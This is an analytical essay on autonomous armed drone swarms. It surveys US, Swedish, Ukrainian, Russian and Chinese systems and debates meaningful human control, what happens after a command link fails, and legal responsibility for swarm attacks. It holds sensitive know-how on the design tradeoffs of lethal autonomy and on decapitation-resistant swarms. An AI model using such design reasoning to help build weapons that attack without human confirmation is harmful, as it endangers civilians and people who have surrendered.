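An operator might tell a group of boats and drones to search a coastline, look first at fast-moving vessels, stay off the radio and keep out of a certain area. The software would translate this into commands each machine can carry out, choosing from actions approved for that type of vehicle. It would also keep logs for later review, according to AI Spectrum India.

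This could be either mission command, since the human states an aim and the machines work out the details, or centralized control with a more convenient interface. If the software runs on one computer beside the operator and sends each drone its task, destroying that computer could stop the whole group. The group is more likely to keep working if every drone carries a copy of the software and the current plan. The launch announcement does not require either arrangement.

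Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported a further Pentagon statement, issued on 19 November 2026. In it, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps lead the work on the new command, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The Pentagon expects the software to reduce operators' workload and will publish the results when the challenge ends. The statement includes no rule for what the machines should do if that operator dies or loses contact.

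One company, Scout AI, told NextGenDefense that its Fury Orchestrator software can "work in degraded comms", but coping with a weak link is much easier than coping with the operator's death. The software took an order to find and destroy a target, had a person confirm it, and sent several ground vehicles into hidden positions. Drones launched from the vehicles shared sensor data and searched for the target. One drone then attacked while another watched and wrote a report.

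The Pentagon is also still buying drones that leave every decision to a pilot. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, a British-Ukrainian model controlled through a 20-kilometre fibre-optic cable scored highest in the first phase of the Pentagon's 2026 contest for small attack drones, with 99.3 points to the runner-up's 87.5. Because the cable resists jamming, the drone has less need to make its own decisions, but the pilot remains as valuable a target as before.

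### Swarm Forge and the white pickups

Swarm Forge, another Pentagon programme, tests armed swarms in the field. It selected 27 companies for rounds of trials called Crucibles. A defence official described the human role as "over the loop". The drones can find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice.

The trial in June 2026 showed why that confirmation matters. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. The official suspected that this came from earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. The human commanders rejected the targets, InternetUA reported, citing Bloomberg.

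The proposals were wrong both because the trucks were civilian and because they were outside the permitted area. A fixed boundary is one of the simplest limits to set before launch, so a swarm that can't reliably keep to it is poorly suited to continuing an attack alone. If these drones had lost their link and had authority to act without confirmation, nobody could have rejected the targets.

The official also said the Pentagon had not yet found one company that could do everything it needed, and expected to combine several. Supplying enough computing power on board was still difficult, and someone at another competing company said radio links were too.

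The US Army also used swarms in an exercise at Fort Bragg in August 2026, alongside autonomous trucks, mine detectors and robots that clear a path through obstacles. A human had to authorise the weapon on a turret for shooting down drones, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Auterion's Florida and Maryland tests

Auterion, whose software runs on other manufacturers' drones, held a live-fire test at Camp Blanding in Florida. One operator commanded three drones with armour-piercing warheads, and they destroyed three targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes. The software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach, and kept the drones out of each other's way.

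The company said, in an account carried by Defense and Munitions, that this was the first time any company had shown one person making several lethal strikes with small, cheap drones in a live-fire test. It also called the environment realistic and said the test proved that swarm tactics were "operational, not theoretical". InternetUA added that the targets were inflatable tanks. These could not drive away, hide or shoot back, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform in combat, though it does show that the software can coordinate three strikes.

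The drones seem to have made few decisions together beyond how to avoid collisions. Auterion did not report that they could exchange targets if one went down, or say what they would have done if the operator had been lost before authorising the strikes.

In the later test in Maryland, five drones hit an old tank with chalk. If someone had shot down the lead drone before the operator had chosen the aim points through its camera, he would have lost the picture and might have needed a replacement drone. Once he pressed the button, losing him or the lead drone would have made little difference to the other four, because each was locked on to its own part of the tank and would have followed the tank if it had moved.

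In this phase the attack resists decapitation well because the operator has already made the important decisions, not because the drones share command. Five guided missiles with five chosen aim points would be just as hard to stop by killing the person who launched them. Before the operator presses the button, the same group depends heavily on one person and one camera.

Auterion has since flown two swarms of 11 drones each, but its drones in Ukraine act alone. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said they had made 6,000 autonomous strikes there, including hundreds in which software helped to recognise the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he could not comment. Even if the figures are right, they are not evidence about swarms. Meier also said that a human commander currently checks every target before a strike, but that the technology can already do the whole job without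 one.

### Sweden's and China's swarms

The Swedish company Saab designed the control software for a surveillance swarm that Sweden's defence minister announced in January 2025. The demonstration video showed ten quadcopters sending pictures to people on the ground. In *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a Saab spokesperson says that one operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone.

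An ordinary phone could make command easier to conceal than a vehicle full of screens. A phone could also make it easier to pass control to another soldier, provided that the second soldier's phone has access and the swarm accepts its orders. Saab did not say whether control can be passed this way.

The drones in Saab's swarm carry different sensors, payloads and communications equipment, which makes the swarm more versatile but may make some members harder to replace. If only two of the ten could reach a distant operator, for example, losing them could cut off the other eight. A surveillance swarm that is cut off can fly home, and small drones of this kind can usually fly for only about 30 minutes anyway.

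Chinese developers have published more about the size of their swarms than about how they are commanded. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) flew 119 fixed-wing drones together, beating Perdix's 103. In 2020 one of its institutes released a video of drones launching from 48 tubes on a truck and of others dropping from helicopters. A truck carrying dozens of drones is worth attacking before it launches them. The video showed the drones taking off and flying in formation, which a pre-programmed group could also do, but not how they would divide up targets or respond to losing an operator.

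### Swarmer's software in combat

Swarmer's software lets drones decide more together than they did in Auterion's tests. Once the operator has ordered a strike, the bombers decide which of them acts and when, based on distance, battery charge and remaining bombs. They continue until they recognise that they have destroyed the target, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

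The operator can also abort the mission, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to limit the enemy's opportunities for interference. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in that time, so an order to abort may arrive too late even when the link works perfectly. The restriction should also make the operator harder to locate, because the enemy has fewer transmissions to detect.

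A crew consists of an operator, a planner and a navigator, and a swarm is typically one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, so there are usually as many people as drones. The planner might be able to take over if the operator is killed, but nobody has reported such a case. The reconnaissance drone is also a weak point, because the operator picks targets from its video. The drones cannot evade fire, so a defender who spots the reconnaissance drone has a good chance of hitting it.

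Swarmer says its software is designed to manage up to 690 drones, but its largest reported test used 25. A group of 690 would need to make many more decisions without its operator, or wait much longer for the operator to make each one.

### Russian drones and their relays

In August 2025, the Russian state news agency TASS quoted an unnamed defence-industry source as saying that Russian forces had used combat to test AI that lets one operator control several small attack drones. The operator steers one drone while the others hold course to save battery, then switches to another. The source also claimed that this would shorten training by one or two months, which would help an army short of pilots. The Institute for the Study of War relayed these claims without confirming them.

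By this description, the drones queue for the operator's attention and make no decisions together. The arrangement requires fewer pilots but does not distribute command, because every drone in the queue loses its pilot if the operator dies.

Russian developers are adding other control nodes. A pro-Kremlin military blogger described a fibre-optic relay drone that can serve several attack drones and extend their reach to up to 60 kilometres. Shooting down the relay could cut off all the drones that depend on it.

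### One pilot per drone in Operation Spiderweb

Command in Operation Spiderweb was closer to that of ordinary piloted drones, although the operation looked more like a swarm than most of these systems do. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the 117 drones had a corresponding number of operators, or about one pilot each. The pilots reportedly controlled them from far away through Russian mobile-phone networks. People had coordinated the targets and timing in advance, and there is no public evidence that the drones divided the work among themselves.

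If one pilot had been killed during the attack, Ukraine would have lost roughly one drone. The mobile networks were a more serious weakness because many drones depended on them at once. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that some drones lost their signal and then used AI to continue along a planned route to their targets. If this is accurate, those drones kept working without operator control even though they weren't part of a swarm. Combat reports of what happens after a link fails are rare, and this one comes from the service that ran the operation.

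### When one operator becomes a better target

Putting more drones under one operator can make that operator more valuable to the enemy, even if the average loss stays the same.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of thirty drones under either thirty pilots or three operators, the enemy has a one in ten chance of killing each person on any given day. The army would lose control of an average of three drones a day under either arrangement. But with three operators, the enemy would kill at least one on 27% of days, leaving ten or more drones without direction. With thirty pilots, a loss that large would happen on fewer than one day in a thousand.

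The enemy also has more reason to target an operator who controls several drones. A missile too expensive to use on a pilot with one cheap drone may be worth firing at an operator with ten. Rubicon already hunted crews that flew drones one at a time, so an operator with a whole swarm would presumably attract more effort.

Having fewer operators also has advantages. An army with three operators instead of thirty has fewer people to hide and can give each one a better shelter, more decoys and a trained deputy. It can also place them further from the front if the drones need little live video.

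The effect of killing an operator depends on when he dies. In the Maryland test, the operator stopped being a useful target once he pressed the button. Swarmer's operator stays important for longer, because the bombers need an order to strike.

### The systems compared

| System | What people decide | What the drones decide together | If the operator or lead drone is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix (US, 2016) | Tasks | Formation and positions | No lead drone, according to the Pentagon; loss of the operator not reported |
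| CODE (US, 2018) | Objectives | How to share the work and respond to threats | Drones pursued the plan after losing the link, according to DARPA |
| Orchestrator challenge (US, 2026) | Aims, limits, timing and priorities | Depends on the entry | Results not yet published |
| Auterion, Florida (company account) | Objectives and permission to strike | How to fly without colliding | Not reported |
| Auterion, Maryland | Five aim points and the order to attack | Little after the order | Serious before the order; little effect afterwards |
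| Saab (company account) | Tasks for one or more swarms | Not described in detail | Not reported |
| CETC (China, 2020 video) | Not described in detail | Not described in detail | Not reported |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Search area, strike and abort orders | Which bomber acts, and when | Not reported |
| Russian multi-drone control (TASS source) | Steering, one drone at a time | Nothing reported | Not reported |
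| Operation Spiderweb (Ukraine, 2025) | Targets, timing and most of the flying | Nothing reported | Some drones continued on planned routes, according to the SBU |

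## Whether people can control a swarm that outlives its command link

Public accounts of drone swarms rarely describe what the drones would do once nobody could communicate with them. People who debate such cases usually ask whether the swarm would remain under meaningful human control, the standard that people must know enough about each use of force, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. They agree on the term far more than on what it requires.

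Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, described the group's requirements in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people involved must be accountable for the outcome. Trabucco noted that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. Every weapon must comply with the existing rules, but how much human control is needed for compliance is open to argument.

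### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, approached the problem by asking what the human is for. They gave people three roles:

- Stopping failures. A person steps in when a weapon is about to hit civilians because of a malfunction or a mistake that a trained soldier would notice.
- Bearing accountability. A person knows and decides enough for a court to hold them responsible if the attack is a crime.
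- Exercising moral agency. A person, and not a machine, makes the decision to take a life.

On this account, control is meaningful only if people fill all three roles. An officer who signs the launch order and then loses contact with the swarm may still be accountable, but cannot stop a failure.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also adapted a scale of five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
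2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

They would require one of the top two levels unless states agreed on an exception, and they reject level 5 in almost all cases. They treat swarming as a reason for more control because it makes a weapon harder to predict. But a swarm's level can change during a flight. If the drones need approval for each target but may attack without it when the link fails, they start at level 3 and drop to level 5 when someone jams the radio.

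### The recall argument

The case against such a swarm can be put in four steps:

1. To control an attack, a person must be able to stop it.
2. To stop it, the person needs a link to the drones.
3. Designers build a decapitation-resistant swarm to carry on without that link.
4. Therefore, once the link fails, nobody controls the attack.

The first step is too strong. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, yet few people would say the crew has lost control of it. The shell lands within about a minute, and a crew that has just checked the target has good reason to think nothing has changed. The ability to stop an attack matters more when the attack lasts longer.

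Amoroso and Tamburrini reasoned similarly about missiles. They counted a person firing a salvo at a particular line of tanks as the highest level of control, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank twice. They were more doubtful about Britain's Brimstone missile when it searches an area marked by its operator and finds a target there itself. An earlier version could work only that way, which did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini worried more about Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars, because in that time civilians may appear or the enemy may move a radar next to a school.

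In Auterion's chalk demonstration in Maryland, which was separate from its live-fire test in Florida, the drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, which takes about ten seconds at 20 metres per second. The first step of the argument applies only weakly to these drones, and much more strongly to a swarm that hunts vehicles along a road for an hour.

The second step conflates losing the operator with losing the link. If the enemy kills the operator but the radio still works, a deputy can send the recall order, provided the deputy knows the swarm is in the air and can prove the order is genuine. A stop order is also very short, so it may get through jamming that blocks video. An attack can also end without a link, when a timer or the batteries run out. But people do need a link to stop an attack for a reason that arises after launch and that the drones cannot detect.

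Even a working command link may not be enough to control a swarm. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a paper on the website of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes four ways to steer one. An operator can switch the swarm to another pre-programmed behaviour, adjust settings such as the distance between drones, steer selected members and let the rest react, or place virtual markers that attract or repel the drones. Most of these methods work indirectly, by changing how individual drones respond, and the group's behaviour changes as a result, often after a delay.

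Operators also find it hard to see what state a swarm is in. Verbruggen gave the example of a half-scattered swarm that breaks up further when the operator repeatedly orders it to regroup, when waiting would have been better. Some researchers she cited doubted that an operator could reliably abort the mission of a swarm that had begun to act dangerously. Her evidence came mostly from simulations and laboratories. A simple order for each drone to cease attacking should be easier to carry out than a change of formation, but it still has to arrive in time.

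The third step is true only of some swarms, because designers choose which tasks survive the loss of a control node. A swarm could replace its lead drone, avoid collisions and find its way home without an operator, yet still need a person's permission for every strike. Such a swarm would be hard to break up, but an enemy could end its attack by killing the operator. The recall argument applies to swarms that keep their authority to attack after the link is lost.

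Russia already seems to use single drones of this kind. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, reports that the wreckage held a small computer but no radio antenna. Operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station. Once it got close, its software chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone then failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

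The account comes from Ukrainian officials, but they had physical evidence, including unencrypted targeting code that they could read. The drone had no antenna, so it presumably could not have received a recall order. It flew in a wave of about six drones, none of which transmitted, and there is no sign that they coordinated. The case shows that an army will give up the ability to recall its drones, but it does not show how a swarm behaves without recall.

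### Supervising many drones while the link works

The recall argument also assumes that the operator had control before the link failed, which depends partly on how many drones one person is watching. One operator directed three armed drones in Auterion's Florida test, according to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). Hepworth and colleagues cited evidence that one person can manage up to 80. The figure for the Swedish system is 100, according to heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*, which adds that the system's readiness for real operations still needed checking.

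These figures measure different things. An operator can send 100 drones to search a forest with one instruction, but has to review each target they propose to attack separately. Suppose each drone proposes a target every two minutes. The operator then has 40 seconds per decision with three drones, 1.5 seconds with 80, and 1.2 seconds with 100. Neither of the last two is enough time to look at a picture and check whether the vehicle is a tractor.

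Even at a slower pace, a person watching a swarm does not necessarily control it. Verbruggen found that supervising automated systems is less tiring but more boring than steering them, and that an operator who has to take over in an emergency first needs time to work out what is happening. Amoroso and Tamburrini added that people trust machines too much, especially when their only job is to override decisions the machine has already made. Trabucco suggested that an operator might also respond differently to a screen showing a 95% chance that the target is an enemy than to one showing a 5% chance that it is not.

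People can catch a swarm's mistakes under good conditions. In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial, human commanders rejected the white pickups that the drones had flagged as targets. But a tired operator who approves a target every second or two loses much of that ability, even when the link works.

### Ten drones and a ceasefire

Suppose a commander authorises ten drones to attack an armoured column on a stretch of road until three o'clock. At ten past two, an enemy shell kills the operator and destroys the control station. At twenty past two, either the crews in the column surrender or a ceasefire between the two governments takes effect, but nobody can relay this to the drones.

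When a swarm loses contact, it takes a default action that its designers or commanders chose in advance. There are three main options.

| Default | If nothing else changes | If the crews surrender | If a ceasefire begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort at once | The attack fails | No further strikes | No further strikes |
| Hold fire for 15 minutes, then abort | The attack resumes only if someone restores contact | No strikes unless someone orders them | No strikes unless someone orders them |
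| Continue until three o'clock | The attack goes ahead as planned | Drones may kill people who have surrendered | Strikes may go on for 40 minutes into the ceasefire |

Aborting protects the crews best, but it lets the enemy end the attack by jamming the link or killing the operator. Armed drones flying home may also lead the enemy to the launch site, and drones that land elsewhere leave live explosives for civilians to find.

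Holding fire gives a deputy time to take over and pass on the news of the ceasefire. While they wait, the drones use up their batteries and circle within range of enemy guns. They also need a second default for when the wait runs out, so holding fire only postpones the choice.

Of the possible responses to a lost command link, continuing the mission is the most resistant to decapitation and the most dangerous. Better software could help drones recognize a surrender, since a camera might show soldiers climbing out of their vehicles with their hands up. It could not help them detect a ceasefire agreed in a distant capital, which changes nothing that their cameras can see.

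Holding and then aborting is the easiest default to defend if the command link is lost during an hour-long attack on vehicles with people inside. Continuing is reasonable on a ten-second flight towards a target that a person has just checked, and sudden manoeuvres near the target could cause more harm than finishing the attack.

No default solves the problem, because the drones cannot tell a dead operator from a jammed link or a commander who is staying off the radio to avoid detection. If the swarm stops when it hears nothing, the enemy can stop it by silencing the commander, but if it continues, it will do so even when the silenced commander would have called it off. Command concealment makes this worse. When an operator transmits once a minute, as Swarmer's does, a few missed signals give the drones reason to suspect trouble, but they get no such warning from an operator who stays quiet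 for an hour.

Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute opens with an imagined case of a bad default. A drone asks for permission to strike a vehicle before it enters a residential area. The operator is still thinking when the time runs out. Someone evidently decided long before the flight that the drone should treat no answer as approval, so it attacks and kills six noncombatants.

### When only six drones hear the recall

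Suppose a deputy finds a working radio at half past two and sends a recall order. Six of the ten drones receive it and turn back, but hills or jamming block the signal to the other four.

The six can pass the recall order on if they can still reach the four. Otherwise, the four lose contact with six members at once, as if the enemy had shot them down. A swarm that recovers well from losses would then divide the six drones' targets among the four. The recall might therefore save fewer people than it seems to. With one warhead each, the four can still destroy four vehicles, including the most valuable ones that the six had been approaching. With three bombs each, they carry twelve, enough for a column of ten vehicles.

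Majority voting, which helps a swarm agree on a search plan, is a poor way to handle a recall. If four drones heard the order and six did not, the six could outvote the four and the swarm would ignore a lawful command. It is safer for every drone to obey any single recall order that it can verify as genuine. An enemy who captured the means of verification could then send the whole swarm home with one false message. That risk seems acceptable for an armed swarm, because missing a real recall may kill people who have surrendered, which is worse than wasting a mission.

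The deputy also does not know what the four drones are doing. They may be silent because the enemy has destroyed them or because they are preparing their next attack. A commander could honestly tell the other side that the attack is over except for up to four drones that may not have heard. That warning might save lives and even the ceasefire, but it would not give the commander control of the drones.

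### Limits of area, time and target

The most developed answer is that people can control a swarm before launch by limiting what it may attack, where and when. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argued that human approval of every attack has become unworkable. He said that jamming cuts the link, there are too many drones to watch, and an operator who approves targets in seconds gives only formal approval to the machine's choice.

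Carey proposed dividing the battlefield into cells on a map. Commanders would rate the risk in each cell, limit what machines may do there, and set when that permission expires. Testers would separately certify how well each system performs each kind of task. In an empty cell, a certified drone could attack a defined type of target without human approval. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher certification or direct human control. Each drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its behaviour on crossing a cell boundary or at a set time without receiving a message. When its permission expired, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission.

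This reply is right that stopping an attack doesn't always take a link. Armies already use boundaries this way, for example when they declare no-fire areas. In the ceasefire case, a cell that expired at three o'clock would end the attack then, even if every commander were dead.

A time limit on permission to attack does not stop the swarm as soon as a ceasefire begins. If the ceasefire is equally likely to begin at any moment during an hour-long window, the attack overruns it by 30 minutes on average. A ten-minute window cuts that to five minutes, but somebody must then renew the permission over a link every ten minutes, so shorter windows make the swarm more dependent on its commander.

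Carey raised this difficulty himself about a different method, relying only on a program chosen before launch. He rejected that method because "a program the commander cannot change when it matters is not sufficient". The Lieber Institute proposal improves on it by letting the program vary from place to place. But a commander with no link cannot redraw the map either, and Carey did not discuss recall, ceasefires or surrender.

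The limits also have to work in practice. Without satellite navigation, a drone estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows over time. If the estimate could be wrong by 500 metres, a boundary 300 metres from a village does not protect the village. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for a cell that requires more accuracy than the drone has. In the Swarm Forge trial, however, the drones proposed targets outside the permitted area even before anyone had cut their command link. A limit on targets also gives little protection against a drone that crashes on the way. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had chosen its target but crashed before reaching it.

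A Swedish test in January 2026 came close to Carey's scheme. A drone flew over a range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes the drone as relying on a map drawn by people. *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that people set the limits and started the mission, and that a pilot stood by but did not have to intervene. Because the link stayed up throughout, the test shows that one drone can choose a target within limits set by people, but not what it would do if those limits were wrong and nobody could reach it.

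Certification may also struggle to keep up with software updates. Scaleout Systems, which supplied the software, can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day, using new data from the drones' sensors, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026). Such an update might have prevented the confusion over the white pickups, but a rating given before the update may not apply to the new version.

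Amoroso and Tamburrini found limits of this kind insufficient by themselves, except where the time and area are so tight that each targeting decision still clearly belongs to a person. That seems the right test. It would allow a strike on a radar five minutes away, but not an hour of attacks on a road.

### Advance directives

A commander could also leave orders for particular events after contact fails, much as patients use an advance directive to state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. The orders might tell the swarm to stop if the crews leave their vehicles or buses appear on the road, and otherwise to continue until three o'clock. Unlike a preset default, which gives one response to lost contact, these orders let the response depend on what the drones detect.

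Like a boundary, a directive is meant to stop an attack without a link. It works better than a boundary when crews surrender, because the drones may be able to recognise the surrender. It doesn't help with events that nobody foresaw or that no sensor can detect. A crew that climbs out to repair a track may look much like one that is surrendering. An enemy who learns which conditions stop an attack can also stage them to save his vehicles.

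The two governments could broadcast a ceasefire signal that every drone is set up to receive. That might work well, but it restores a link, and relying on it would mean accepting that human control requires one, which the directive was meant to deny. The governments would also have to agree on the signal while they were enemies, and a drone with no antenna could not receive it.

The comparison with medicine fails in two ways. Doctors can interpret a vague directive, call the family or ask a colleague, while a swarm has only its sensors and software. Patients who write a careless directive mainly put themselves at risk, but a commander who writes one endangers other people who had no say in it.

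### Control by designers and planners

Trabucco looked for control even earlier, in the decisions of the engineers who set a weapon's boundaries and the planners who sent it to a particular place. She argued that people overlook these decisions when they focus on the operator's last few seconds. People choose where to send an autonomous weapon, and one in an empty stretch of sea poses far less danger to civilians than the same weapon in a city.

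This reply is an objection to the first step of the recall argument, that control requires the ability to stop an attack. It is a useful correction, since a well-chosen mission may never need a recall. But choosing the kind of weapon and where it flies does not give people control over what it does later. In the ceasefire case, the designers and planners may have done everything well at noon and still be unable, at twenty past two, to prevent an attack on people who have surrendered.

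Control exercised in advance may also lie more with a swarm's designers than with its commanders. Verbruggen compared two American air defence systems. Commanders using Aegis, which protects warships, write specific rules for each deployment. Operators of the ground-based Patriot choose from modes programmed by the manufacturer, so the system reflects its designers' intentions more than its operators'. She expected swarm operators to work mostly from similar "playbooks" of ready-made tactics. If so, an engineer who doesn't know the site of an attack may have more influence over it than the officer who orders it.

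Carey and Trabucco disagree about what accountability adds. An advantage of Carey's map is that it records who drew each boundary and when, so investigators know whom to question. Trabucco treats accountability as separate from control because it applies after the attack and does not change how the weapon behaves. She is right about that, since a signature on the map can help a court but only the boundary can restrain a drone. Amoroso and Tamburrini want both accountability and a way to stop failures. In the ceasefire case, these replies do much more for accountability than for stopping failures.

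### The "edge of chaos"

Some military thinkers regard a degree of lost control as desirable. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) traces this idea through American military writing since the 1990s. The idea comes from the study of complex systems such as ant colonies and financial markets, whose many parts react to one another and produce results that nobody planned. Major John Schmitt, who led a revision of the US Marine Corps' command doctrine, wanted organisations "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'", because he thought they adapt best there. According to a Pentagon research publication, commanders can control such systems only indirectly, by keeping behaviour within acceptable bounds.

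Hälterlein objected that an army cannot keep the benefits of this without the danger, because the interactions that let a swarm find an unexpected way around an air defence can also lead it to an unexpected target. Too much interference removes the swarm's ability to adapt, while too little leaves harmful behaviour unchecked. He concluded that neither a person with the power to abort nor limits programmed in advance can eliminate unintended attacks. He would keep legal rules, but wanted lawyers to examine the combined system of people, software and drones, because asking only whether the human or the machine is in charge ignores how each affects what the other does.

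His argument concerns swarms that organise themselves, and it rests on military documents and research papers rather than records of swarms going wrong. He also sets a standard that no weapon meets, because shells and pilots cause unintended deaths too. The useful comparison is how often swarms and other weapons fail, and whether anyone can intervene.

He also understates what limits can do. Some rules hold for a whole swarm if they hold for each drone. If every drone reliably does not attack outside a boundary, the swarm will not attack outside it, however unpredictably the drones interact. But a limit on total harm requires a running count across the swarm, because ten drones could each make a strike on the same street that would be acceptable alone, and together cause more civilian deaths than any commander would have accepted. Four drones that have lost contact with the other six cannot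 keep that count.

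## Who is responsible for what a swarm does

Suppose a commander sends ten drones to attack supply trucks on a road. Shortly before launch, her staff receive a report that buses will evacuate civilians along the same road that afternoon. They could find out the time with one phone call, but nobody calls. The drones lose their link, carry on with the attack and destroy a bus, killing 14 passengers.

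The commander's side broke the law of armed conflict before any drone chose a target, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians. Responsibility for the deaths is harder to assign. Four kinds could apply, and each requires different proof.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | People acting for the state broke one of its international obligations |
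| Individual criminal guilt | Anyone who committed or ordered the crime | A serious violation and a guilty state of mind |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| Maker's liability | Engineers or their company | For a crime, knowing help in committing it; for damages, whatever national law requires |

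### States, soldiers and engineers

State responsibility is the easiest to establish. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for SIPRI, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain that the general rules do not require intent to harm, although a particular obligation may. A state responsible for a violation must end it and make full reparation, even if the enemy has killed the commander and the swarm has kept operating without one.

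States disagree about responsibility for accidents. The United States has argued that unintended harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions. This dispute largely doesn't arise in the bus case, because people had already failed to check the road.

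Convicting an individual is much harder. Contributing to an unlawful attack is not enough, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, because a court must also find intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander's guilt would depend on what she knew:

- If she told the drones to attack buses, she committed a war crime under any definition.
- If she read the report, saw the risk and launched anyway, the answer may depend on the court. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks, which international tribunals have read as including recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires an intentional attack, and many scholars think that excludes recklessness.
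- If she never saw the report, she was at most negligent. Neither treaty treats a negligent attack as a war crime, though some countries could prosecute or discipline her under their own laws.

Failing to take precautions breaks the law of armed conflict but is not by itself a war crime. An unlawful attack can therefore kill 14 people without anyone being guilty of a war crime. The law is also unsettled on whether an operator who still has a link and sees the bus commits a war crime by failing to abort the attack.

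Engineers are further from the attack, so a prosecutor would probably charge them with aiding a war crime and would have to show that they knew their work would assist it. The Rome Statute also requires that they acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. An engineer who finished the software before the war began may not be closely enough connected to the war. A prosecutor may also struggle to find out which of several teams wrote the part that failed. If the engineers worked under a state's direction or control, the state may be responsible for their conduct.

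The victims' families could sue the company for damages without proving a crime, but national law may protect it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about.

### Whether a drone can be a subordinate

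Command responsibility looks like a solution, because a superior can be guilty without having ordered or wanted the crime. Its modern form goes back to 1945, when a US military commission tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. A prosecutor has to prove three things:

1. The accused was a superior with effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime.
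2. The superior knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish those who committed it.

Effective control means a real ability to influence what subordinates do. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), writing about autonomous cyber weapons, argued that a commander keeps effective control of such a weapon by monitoring it in real time and being able to correct its instructions and abort its mission. A commander cannot do this with a swarm that has lost its link. She may still have effective control over the crew who prepared and launched it, because her authority over them comes from rank and organisation.

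The knowledge requirement is easier to apply to a swarm. If the commander had read that the same software mistook civilian pickups for military vehicles in a trial, she would have had good reason to expect the same mistake again. Buchan and Tsagourias would go further and require commanders to keep up with the technology, so a commander who ignored an update that made the weapon more accurate could be negligent. But a deputy who takes over after the commander's death may not even know that the swarm is in the air.

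A commander would have to take most measures to prevent a crime before launch, when she sets the area, the time limit and the response to a lost link. After a crime, she can report it, ground the other drones and discipline the people who prepared the attack.

None of this helps unless a subordinate committed a crime. Some scholars compare a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon to that with a soldier, which would let a court treat the drone as the subordinate. The objections are stronger. A war crime requires a guilty mind, the Rome Statute applies only to human beings, and nobody can punish a drone. States in the CCW talks have also agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines.

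In the bus case, command responsibility applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime, such as by deliberately marking the bus as a target. The lower "should have known" standard does not cover the commander's own careless launch, because it concerns crimes committed by other people.

Jenks and Roff (2022) argued in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the theory of command responsibility will have to change as armed forces adopt autonomous and distributed systems. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) proposed adapting both command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help with a crime.

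### Whether an accountability gap exists

Bo and colleagues gave four reasons why it is difficult to trace a violation by an autonomous weapon back to a person or state:

1. The law is unsettled. States disagree about what the existing rules require of people who use these weapons, so they also disagree about when someone has broken them.
2. The weapons can be unpredictable. This revives old disputes about whether taking a known risk is a crime and when an accident is a violation.
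3. Many people are involved. Programmers, buyers, planners and commanders each make part of the decision, and it may be unclear who had which duty.
4. Investigations change. Software can be too opaque for anyone to explain, but digital logs may also preserve more evidence than a soldier's memory would.

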